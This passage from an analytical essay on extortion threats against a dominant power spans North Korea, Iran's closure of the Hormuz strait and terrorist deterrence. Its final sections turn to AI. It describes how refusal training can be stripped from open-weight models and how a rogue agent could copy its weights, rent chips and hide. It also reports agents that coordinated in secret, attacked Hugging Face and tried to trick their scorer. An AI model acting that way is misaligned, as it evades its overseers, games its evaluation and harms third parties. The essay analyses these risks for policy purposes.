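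North Korea kept making demands, and some succeeded. In 2007 it agreed to disable its facilities at Yongbyon in exchange for more fuel oil and the return of about $25 million that a bank in Macau had frozen under American pressure. In 2008 the United States removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Manyin and Nikitin's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, a report for the US Congress, puts American aid from 1995 to 2008 at more than $1.3 billion, over half of it food. That is roughly $100 million a year, which is a lot of money for North Korea but very little for the United States.

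North Korea gained less from its later, stronger arsenal. By the end of 2017 it had conducted six nuclear tests and launched missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Kim Jong Un obtained two summits with President Trump and a pause in some of the large American exercises with South Korea. At the second summit, in Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main economic sanctions, and Trump refused. In September 2025 Kim said he would talk again if Washington stopped demanding that he disarm. By then the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

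Much of this was hardly extortion. North Korea wanted the bomb for its own protection, so when it accepted payment for a freeze, it was giving up something it valued as well as reducing the danger to others. Its threat to shell Seoul if attacked was deterrence. The clearest extortion was the crises it staged to bring the Americans back to negotiations, which earned it fuel, food and meetings. Sechser and Fuhrmann's distinction holds up fairly well here. The arsenal has helped keep the regime safe, but it has not won an end to sanctions, the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea, or formal acceptance as a nuclear power.

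### The attack on Iran

Iran had no nuclear weapon, but it had come close enough to one to alarm its enemies. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Trump said the bombing had obliterated the programme. Iran then kept inspectors away from the damaged sites, and highly enriched uranium was reportedly in an underground facility that the bombs had not damaged. In February 2026 Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted the programme.

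On 28 February 2026, while negotiations were still under way, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Hundreds of air strikes hit military bases, nuclear sites and government leaders, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Monteiro's theory predicts almost exactly this kind of war, a preventive attack on a minor power that has no great-power protector and may be about to acquire a deterrent.

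The bombing did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The New Indian Express' *Qatari mediators in Tehran for final push to clinch Iran-US peace deal* (2026), an Associated Press report from mid-June, listed that dispute among those a proposed peace deal would leave unresolved. In late September Washington was still asking for nuclear concessions. Iranian officials have since suggested that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if anyone attacks it again.

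### Closing the Strait of Hormuz

Iran could also threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a channel between Iran and Oman that is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait. Iran had hinted that it would disrupt shipping if attacked, and earlier in February it had briefly closed part of the strait as a warning. America's Joint Chiefs of Staff told Trump that Iran might close the whole strait. He replied that Iran would probably capitulate first, and that if it did not, the military could reopen it.

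The threat did not deter Trump because he thought that Iran was unlikely to carry it out and that the damage would be small if it did. Both beliefs were wrong. Within hours of the first strikes, Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned ships by radio to stay out, and tanker traffic soon fell almost to zero. The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126.

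Iran did this with speedboats, drones, missiles and mines, against the strongest navy in the world. Shipowners have a critical risk too, and it is low because the profit from one voyage is small compared with the loss of a tanker and its crew. Iran therefore did not have to stop every ship, since a modest chance of a hit keeps most of them in port. Insurers reinforced the effect by withdrawing standard cover from 5 March. The American navy said it had destroyed sixteen minelayers by 10 March, but it could not make shipowners feel safe.

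By the end of March, Iran was letting ships from China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan through the strait, and one ship reportedly paid $2 million to use a channel under Iranian control. Such exemptions work as assurances because they show other countries that they can buy or negotiate their way to safety. The mines made those assurances less reliable, because Iran reportedly lost track of some of them and so could not have reopened the whole strait at once.

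### The June memorandum and its collapse

In late March and early April Trump threatened to destroy Iran's infrastructure unless it reopened the strait. A ceasefire on 8 April was supposed to reopen it, but talks in Islamabad failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. Each side was now severely restricting the trade of the other or its partners. On 17 April Iran announced that commercial ships could pass, but the United States kept its blockade, and Iran reimposed its restrictions the next day.

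On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and both blockades. The United States also lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil exports. This was the largest concession Iran had won, and it lasted about three weeks. Israel kept striking southern Lebanon, home of Iran's ally Hezbollah, and on 20 June Iran said it had closed the strait again because the strikes broke the agreement. The US military denied that the strikes broke it. In early July Iran hit several commercial ships, and by 8 July the truce was over. Washington restored the oil sanctions and, on 14 July, the blockade. Later that month Gulf News' *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Strait of Hormuz management* described the renewed American attacks as an effort to end Iran's control of the strait.

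Iran then tried to make that control permanent. In late August, while the strait remained largely shut, its foreign minister discussed a joint shipping corridor and mine clearance with Oman (Naharnet, *Iran and Oman hold talks on managing Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz* (Elwelly and Alashray, 2026) reports that Iran agreed a few days later to list its conditions for normal traffic, after an envoy from Qatar, the main mediator, pressed it to respect freedom of navigation.

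The two sides were close on the outline of a deal. In September, negotiators in New York explored a phased exchange in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would end its blockade, perhaps with access to frozen Iranian assets. But each side wanted concessions before it gave up its leverage, as The Korea Times' *US, Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026) reported. This is a clear example of Fearon's commitment problem. If Iran reopens the strait first, it has little leverage left to get its assets unfrozen, and if Washington lifts the blockade first, it has less leverage to obtain nuclear concessions. Dividing a deal into small steps can help, because neither side then has to trust the other with much at a time.

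Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that shipping could resume within seven days of the United States accepting a plan sent through Qatar, but Trump rejected it. *Qatari mediators press peace deal between US and Iran* (Holland and AlaaElDin, 2026) reported that Trump denied having been willing to ease sanctions and release frozen funds in return for nuclear concessions. He insisted that Iran would eventually "give up", according to *‘Trump is trapped’* (Ben Ari, 2026). On 4 October the speaker of Iran's parliament said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions from the June agreement.

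### Iran's leverage wears down

Meanwhile Saudi Arabia sent more of its crude by pipeline to the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates sent some to a port outside the strait. American forces cleared mines and escorted tankers along the Omani side. Sharifi reported in *Iran's Hormuz Leverage Is Fading, But It Isn't Gone* that exports from the Gulf were close to their prewar level by the start of October, although tankers still faced serious risks and depended on American protection and costly detours. In the week ending 18 October, the ship-tracking firm Kpler counted more than 24 million barrels a day leaving the Middle East by all routes, compared with 23.3 million before the war. Its preliminary estimate for the strait was about 14 million, or 82 per cent of the prewar flow.

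Because the United States had less damage to fear, its critical risk was higher, and Iran had to be more convincing to get the same concession. Iran responded with more attacks. Twelve ships reported being hit in the week of 5 to 11 October, the most in any week of the war, and the oil price rose above $100 again. In November Trump's party lost control of Congress in a landslide that many observers blamed partly on the war and its effect on prices. Iran could therefore still hurt American policymakers even with most of the oil flowing.

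Despite this pain, the United States and Iran had not reached a deal by early December. During the autumn the White House described Iran as in "very bad condition" and kept up the blockade while Tehran considered another ceasefire proposal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to maintain Iran blockade as Qatar mediates ceasefire deal*. The US military tightened the blockade on 20 November. On 22 November Araghchi, speaking for Iran, called reopening the strait "not difficult" but said that the blockade had to end, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran talks* (2026), which cites Iranian state television. A naval information centre counted 17 attacks on ships in the strait between 1 and 29 November and still rated the danger as severe. In early December the blockade was still in force, and the strait was dangerous but passable. The war had by then cost the United States more than $48 billion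 in military spending alone.

Iran's conduct combined self-defence and extortion. If the default is that each side leaves the other alone, closing the strait in reply to an attack was retaliation, and offering to reopen it in return for an end to the attacks and the blockade was a demand to restore that default. Charging tolls to ships from uninvolved countries was extortion by almost any standard. The demand for sanctions relief and the release of frozen assets is harder to classify, because Iran regards the sanctions as an earlier failure to leave it alone. A dominant power can expect the same ambiguity from most of its opponents, and it will find it hard to persuade others that their demands are blackmail.

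Other governments may draw the simpler lesson that nuclear weapons prevent attack. Iran suffered two major attacks in nine months without a bomb, while nuclear-armed North Korea has suffered none. They may also remember Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003, and Libya, whose ruler gave up his weapons programmes that year and was overthrown in 2011. But the bomb does not fully explain why Iran was attacked and North Korea was not. North Korea escaped attack for more than a decade before it tested a weapon, because of its artillery and its neighbour China. Iran could also do great harm without a bomb, but its enemies attacked anyway, in part because the American president did not believe Iran would carry out that harm.

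### How far the comparison reaches

Two prominent threateners are a small sample, and people know about them because their disputes became crises. Even larger collections of cases include few in which a weak state demanded something from a sole superpower and threatened terrible harm. The record does not establish how often such a demand would succeed.

Iran's pressure was also economic and gradual, so exporters had months to build up other routes and the United States could respond one step at a time. A released pathogen would not allow time for either. But gradual harm has an advantage for the threatener, who can carry out a small part of the threat to show that it is serious and hold back the rest. The forty people with a pathogen would find it much harder to give a small demonstration.

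Other great powers have supported some of these weaker states. China has a defence treaty with North Korea, Russia signed one in 2024, and China buys most of Iran's oil. By 2026 few people would have called the world unipolar without qualification. If one power had been far stronger than all the others, these states would have had less protection and, by Monteiro's reasoning, more cause to seek highly destructive weapons. They would also have had fewer friendly powers to persuade them to settle. In the Kosovo war of 1999, Monteiro notes, Russia first gave Serbia hope and then helped persuade it to accept NATO's terms.

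Finally, the United States did not have superhuman AI. It could not confidently locate all of Iran's enriched uranium, and in late August it was still announcing that it had cleared mines from the main shipping lanes. A power with far better AI might have found the uranium and the mines within days, or might have judged Iran's intentions correctly before the first strike. It would still have been dealing with a state, which has a capital, ports and a government that wants to survive, rather than a group of forty people with no oil exports to blockade.

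## Which threateners can be deterred, and which can be bargained with

Iran has ports to blockade and frozen money to recover, so the United States could both hurt it and offer it something. The forty people with the pathogen give a dominant power much less to work with. Five questions help to sort threateners of every kind:

1. Can the power identify the threatener?
2. Does the threatener have something to lose?
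3. Does it want something that the power could grant?
4. Can its leaders control its members?
5. Can it prove that it has given up the weapon?

The country knows who the forty people are and where they work, and most of them presumably want to live. The country could also free their founder tomorrow. It is doubtful that their leaders can control them, especially if the most fanatical member keeps the vials. Proving that no vials remain is nearly impossible, because one could be in a freezer in another city.

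### What deterrence needs and what bargaining needs

To deter an attack by threatening punishment, a power has to know whom to punish, and the threatener must have something that punishment would take away. Its leaders also need enough control over their followers to hold them back. But the power does not have to grant anything, and the threatener can keep its weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for four decades without giving up their missiles or their aims.

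A power can bargain only with a threatener that wants something the power could grant and whose leaders can deliver their side of the deal. The threatener must also prove that the weapon is gone, unless the power is willing to face the same demand again. But the threatener can stay anonymous, as long as messages and payments reach it, and it may have nothing to lose. A dying man who doesn't fear punishment can still make a deal for his brother's release from prison.

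Deterrence by denial is the least demanding, since a good vaccine may discourage anyone who wants an attack to succeed, whoever they are.

Concessions can also help deter attacks, but only if the giver can take them back, as Trager and Zagorcheva point out in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005). Yearly aid can be stopped, but the release of captured militants usually cannot be reversed. Freeing the group's founder would therefore give the country little leverage over the group, because the founder could disappear the same night.

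### Deterring terrorists through their cause and their helpers

In 2002 the George W. Bush administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva trace this view to the beliefs that terrorists are irrational, that they are too committed to fear death, and that they have no "return address" for retaliation. They give the first belief little weight. Deterrence requires only that costs and benefits influence a group's decisions enough, and groups that plan for years, or work with ideological opponents when it suits them, evidently weigh both.

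Commitment is a more serious obstacle to deterrence, but a large attack needs financiers, suppliers and hosts as well as people willing to die. A financier may have a house and a bank account to lose. Helpers are also easier to deter early in a plot, when success is uncertain. Suppose a supplier values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 50 by going to prison. On the eve of an attack with an 80 per cent chance of success, his expected gain is 80, so even the certainty of prison would not deter him. Two years earlier, when the plot had a 10 per cent chance, his expected gain was 10, and a chance of prison above 20 per cent would have deterred him.

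A state can also threaten the cause of people who do not fear for their lives. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines, and had let al-Qaida and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah train fighters in its camps. The United States, which had little stake in the local conflict, threatened to put the Front on its list of terrorist organisations, and later to withhold $30 million in aid from the region. In November 2002 the Front promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that funded itself largely through kidnapping.

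Force achieved less against Abu Sayyaf itself. In 2002 about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the violence moved to another island. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that a state can influence a terrorist group without finding every member, because it can put the group's goal further out of reach, for instance by arming the government the group is fighting. The most devoted groups have the most to fear from such a setback.

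In their best example, however, the Front faced a modest demand. It had to stop helping in other people's wars but could keep negotiating over its own cause. An extortionist's demand usually concerns the cause itself. A group that threatens a city to win self-rule does not yet have self-rule, so threatening to withhold it adds little.

Restraint may also be temporary. Trager and Zagorcheva praise a 1996 agreement under which Hezbollah stopped attacking targets inside Israel, but within months of their article's publication, a Hezbollah raid across the border started a war. They warn that a group may stay quiet while it prepares a larger strike, so that deterrence seems to work until it fails badly. They also accept that no threat will stop highly motivated groups whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's, though they put only parts of al-Qaida in this class. The class may be small,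 but it could account for much of the danger from a weapon that a few people can use. When a plot needs fewer helpers, the state also has fewer people it can threaten.

### From states to lone individuals

These are rough judgements about a typical member of each class:

| Threatener | Identifiable? | Something to lose? | Grantable aim? | Control over members? | Proof of disarmament? | Deterrence | Bargaining |
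|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Partial | Strong | Possible |
| Territorial insurgents | Usually | Yes | Often | Partial | Partial | Fair | Possible |
| Transnational terrorist network | Sometimes | Mainly its cause and helpers | Seldom | Varies | Very hard | Weak to fair | Poor |
| Criminal gang | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Very hard | Fair | Possible, but demands may recur |
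| Apocalyptic cult | Often | Little | No | Strong | Very hard | Weak | None |
| Lone individual | Seldom in advance | Varies | Varies | Complete | Very hard | Weak | Occasional |

States are generally the easiest threateners to deter and bargain with, though some act through other groups. According to Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026), state sponsors often press the groups they support not to claim attacks, so that they can deny involvement. Insurgents with territorial aims tend to want credit for their attacks. The Baloch Liberation Front, a separatist group in Pakistan, claimed 95 per cent of its attacks, while Islamic State's branch in Mozambique claimed 21 per cent. However, insurgent leaders do not always control their fighters. A faction known as the Pentagon Gang broke away from the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in 2001 and continued to kidnap people.

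Attackers claimed only 8 to 13 per cent of terrorist attacks each year from 2018 to 2022. Kearns (2021), in *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?*, reports that others attribute about half of unclaimed attacks to a specific group. Together these figures suggest that roughly 45 per cent of attacks have no known perpetrator to punish.

Transnational networks also differ in their leaders' ability to call off an attack. *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (Ackerman 2019) describes a study of eight complex terrorist attacks. Leaders kept control in four and left decisions to the attackers in three. In the remaining case, the attackers followed a fixed script and could not ask for new orders, so a deal with the leaders would have come too late. The study suggests that leaders delegate mostly when they see threats to their survival everywhere. A dominant power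 that hunts a network relentlessly may therefore destroy the chain of command it would need for a bargain.

Criminal gangs want money, so a single demand is easy to meet, but it is hard to stop them from demanding more. They have little reason to kill on a large scale, although Ackerman notes the concern that a capable gang might steal nuclear material and pass it to extremists who would use it. The power could try to outbid the extremists, but this might encourage more thefts.

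A lone individual has no followers to control, but is hard to find before an attack. In CTC Sentinel (2022), Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that the most significant new risks of biological attack come largely from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives. In 2001, someone killed five people by posting anthrax to American journalists and senators in letters that contained no demand. The FBI took until 2008 to settle on its suspect, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

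Making a demand can give a loner away. In 1995 Ted Kaczynski, who had been posting bombs to people in American universities and businesses since 1978, promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published his long essay against industrial society. The Washington Post printed it, his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and the police arrested him the next year. Because many threats are hoaxes, a real threatener also has to show that it has the weapon, and the evidence may help the police. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) reports that the FBI opened 181 investigations in 1998 into cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and that about 80 per cent of such incidents were hoaxes. If four threats in five are empty, and a real threatener would act 5 per cent of the time, the overall risk is 1 per cent. This is below the critical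 risk of 3 per cent in the earlier example, so the power would refuse a demand made without such proof.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Much of the inside information comes from interviews with former leaders, some on death row, that Yuki, Hough and colleagues conducted for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011).

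The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He renamed himself Shoko Asahara and predicted an apocalypse. At first he said his followers could avert it, but later he said only they would survive. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. After that humiliation, Asahara set out to bring the apocalypse about. By 1995 he had some 10,000 followers and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. His inner circle included a doctor and a man who had done doctoral research on viruses.

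The cult was incompetent despite its money and educated members. In 1990 members drove around spraying what they took to be botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings, but the bacteria were a harmless strain. Neighbours complained of the smell, and police took samples but did not test them for two years.

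The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. According to Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, the Tokyo attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

Aum did not ask the government for anything in return for not attacking. Tucker lists its aims as proving a prophecy, eliminating enemies, stopping an unfavourable court ruling and seizing control of the government. A government could conceivably have postponed the ruling but could not have granted the other aims, and the cult tried to kill the judges instead of bargaining over the ruling.

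It is less clear whether the police could have deterred Aum. In late 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed. It resumed the biological work in 1992, so fear of the police had delayed that work by perhaps two years. But in 1995 the same fear led to the subway attack, which a Tokyo court later found Asahara had ordered to disrupt a raid he expected. Bleek thinks the lack of consequences for earlier crimes emboldened the cult, whose members had murdered a lawyer, his wife and their one-year-old son in 1989.

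### Who would want to end civilisation

Aum hoped to start a war that would destroy the existing world. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, ask how small a group could do damage on that scale. They define existential terrorism as violence by a non-state group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not the attacker intends it.

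Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to end humanity. One person would find this much harder than a group would, but everyone in the group would have to want human extinction or at least accept it. Few beliefs could unite such a group. One is that the corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow. Another is that humanity must die out so that the rest of nature can live. A third is an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the ethical view that reducing suffering matters most, which might favour ending all human life. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this last belief.

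They think engineered microbes are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly use to do it on their own. A lone saboteur might do it with far less skill by wrecking a mission to deflect an asteroid, but only if a large asteroid were heading for Earth. Overall, they judge the danger extremely low in the near to medium term because of the expertise required. But they warn that AI could lower the barriers considerably, and AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote.

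Very small groups have aspired to mass killing. Tucker describes R.I.S.E., a group of American college students who in 1972 planned to kill most of humanity with bacteria and restart the species with a chosen few. They later narrowed the plan to five states around Chicago, then dropped it when others discovered their bacterial cultures. The two leaders fled to Cuba.

Such people would make poor extortionists because they want the harm itself. In the earlier example, the threatener lost 200 by carrying out the threat. If a group instead gained 500 from mass death, a concession worth 30 would not persuade it to hold back. The group could easily convince the power that it would act, but not that it would stop.

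Most other threateners need the world to go on. Torres (2016) observes in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying humanity, and that North Korea's rulers need a country to rule. Such actors might threaten a catastrophe to win a concession, but they would have strong reasons not to cause one on purpose. They could still cause one by accident. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a "doomsday button" and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them presses it within ten years is over 99 per cent.

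### How much of the danger comes with a demand

No dataset measures what share of the danger comes from extortion, and the available evidence is mixed. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) found that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their use of biological agents secret, often because the plan depends on people thinking the disease is natural. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars to keep voters at home during a local election. Making a demand would have ruined the scheme by exposing it.

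Nuclear weapons seem better suited to blackmail. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review of books on the subject, reports the view that virtually every kind of terrorist group would want a bomb partly to blackmail or deter its opponents. Ackerman counts only 18 recorded plots by non-state actors to obtain nuclear weapons, and he lists coercing or deterring a stronger enemy as just one of seven motives. McIntosh and Storey argued in 2018 that a group with a bomb would have more attractive options than setting it off. A reply, *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), finds their arguments unpersuasive. No terrorist group is known to have had a bomb, so neither view can be tested against a real case.

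Successful extortion produces no attack, so counts of attacks leave it out. Extortion may therefore be more common than low rates of claimed attacks suggest, even though an attacker who stays silent can hardly collect a concession.

My best guess is that extortionists make up most of the actors who could do great harm, but account for a smaller share of the harm such actors are likely to do.

 

Suppose twenty groups acquire a pathogen. Eighteen want concessions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing it if the power refuses. The other two want mass death, and each has an even chance of succeeding. The expected number of attacks is 0.9 from the eighteen and 1 from the two. Meeting every demand would therefore prevent fewer than half of the expected attacks, whereas a vaccine would protect people against both kinds of group.

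## Open-weight models and rogue AI agents as threateners

The twenty groups in that example already had a pathogen. Getting one takes skill as well as intent, and Aum Shinrikyo lacked the skill despite its money and laboratories. AI could supply some of the skill such a group lacks. An AI agent that nobody controls could also make threats itself.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A company that keeps the file private can watch how customers use the model, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

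A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor its use or withdraw access, because people can run copies on their own machines. They can also often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests even without such changes. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, refused none of the cyberattack or hazardous-biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

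A weaker actor might also steal a closed model, which would give it the leader's own system with no lag. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than twenty leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance.

Another route is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American security agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Chinese commentator She Zongming points out in *Has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?* (2026) that Moonshot improved its Kimi model even after American firms strengthened their defences against distillation. That suggests Chinese companies have other ways to catch up, though it does not show how much distillation helped them earlier.

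Training also gets cheaper. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for less than $2 million in four years.

Running the best open model still takes many times the memory of a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which fill 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each. The forty people could rent servers and hope that the rental company did not notice them, or wait for a smaller model. As of August 2025, models that fit on consumer hardware were matching the frontier within a year, according to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI.

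### What a lag of months is worth

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

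The gap is wider for cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found in October that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, lagged by six to seven months. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers are better at preparing their models for tests they can see.

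Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. A dominant power with access to such models would have a longer lead than the published figures suggest.

The lead would also matter more if AI sped up the leader's own research. At ten times the present pace, the leader would make as much progress in 93 days as it now makes in two and a half years. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, says that a lead of a few months could give a massive strategic advantage. The followers might also fall further behind in calendar time if the leader kept its best models private, because they would have nothing new to distil.

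But extortion depends more on what the threatener can do than on how far behind it is. If a certain level of AI is enough to help forty people make a pathogen, they become dangerous when they get access to AI of that level, however far ahead the leader is. The lag gives the leader time to prepare, but faster research lets it do more in that time only where research is the bottleneck. During a 93-day lag, an AI might design a vaccine that would take people years to design, but factories would still have only 93 days to make the doses.

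### How much AI helps people without training

The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models without some of their usual safety filters. Four of those 77 completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

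The AI group did better on most individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Of its members, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit there.

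The effect is much larger on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not making full use of them. However, the sample was small, and some participants had tested AI models before.

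Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing something, may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the trial's conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on an attacker's inexperience for protection.

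METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. It also wants studies of how much AI helps experts. Such studies could be more relevant to extortion, because Aum's scientists were not novices, and accurate advice is more useful to someone with a laboratory and a budget. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a fivefold benefit in a future trial would go with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. The benefit in the 2025 trial was well below fivefold.

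In cybersecurity, the model can do much of the work itself, so the user's skill matters less. AISI let GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model typically stalled about a third of the way through, even though the network had no active defenders. A full run cost an estimated $46. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that a later model, GLM-5.3, could produce working attacks on a popular web browser before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack.

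There is less evidence on how much AI helps beginners in this field. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) found that AI made it easier for newcomers to get started in hacking contests, but the study was a case study, not a controlled trial.

Even if few people ever use such abilities, their existence makes threats harder to dismiss. In the earlier example, the power could refuse an unproven threat because only one in five was real. If real threateners still acted 5 per cent of the time, more than 60 per cent of threats would have to be real before paying became the better choice. Open models would make more threats real, but they would also help hoaxers write convincing ones, so the share of real threats might not rise much. It is more certain that AI could replace some of the experts whom a state might otherwise deter, or persuade to inform on the rest.

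### What a rogue agent would need to survive

An AI agent acting on its own behalf would need computing power, money to pay for it, and enough secrecy to keep both. A closed model would first have to get its weights off its developer's computers, but an open model would not, since anyone can start a copy and leave it running.

Running a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $35,000 a month if it needed sixteen chips that rent for $3 an hour each. An agent that could do skilled programming or commit fraud might earn this much, or a sympathetic human could pay the bills for a while.

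In April 2025 AISI tested some of the necessary skills separately in *RepliBench*. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Models could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. To survive for months, however, an agent would have to combine all these skills while people tried to shut it down.

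In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to capable agents spreading widely. It thought agents could hide by scattering themselves across many small groups of rented or stolen chips.

Extortion would put that secrecy at risk. Once the power receives a demand, it knows there is something to look for and can ask every large cloud company to check its customers. Ted Kaczynski's brother recognized his writing, and investigators might likewise be able to tell which model wrote an AI's messages. A rogue agent that could support itself undetected would therefore have a strong reason never to threaten anyone.

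### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They made no demands, so the incident is evidence about coordination, not extortion. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 then took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing.

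Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Much of this effort was pointless. The agents believed that the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set it up to do so.

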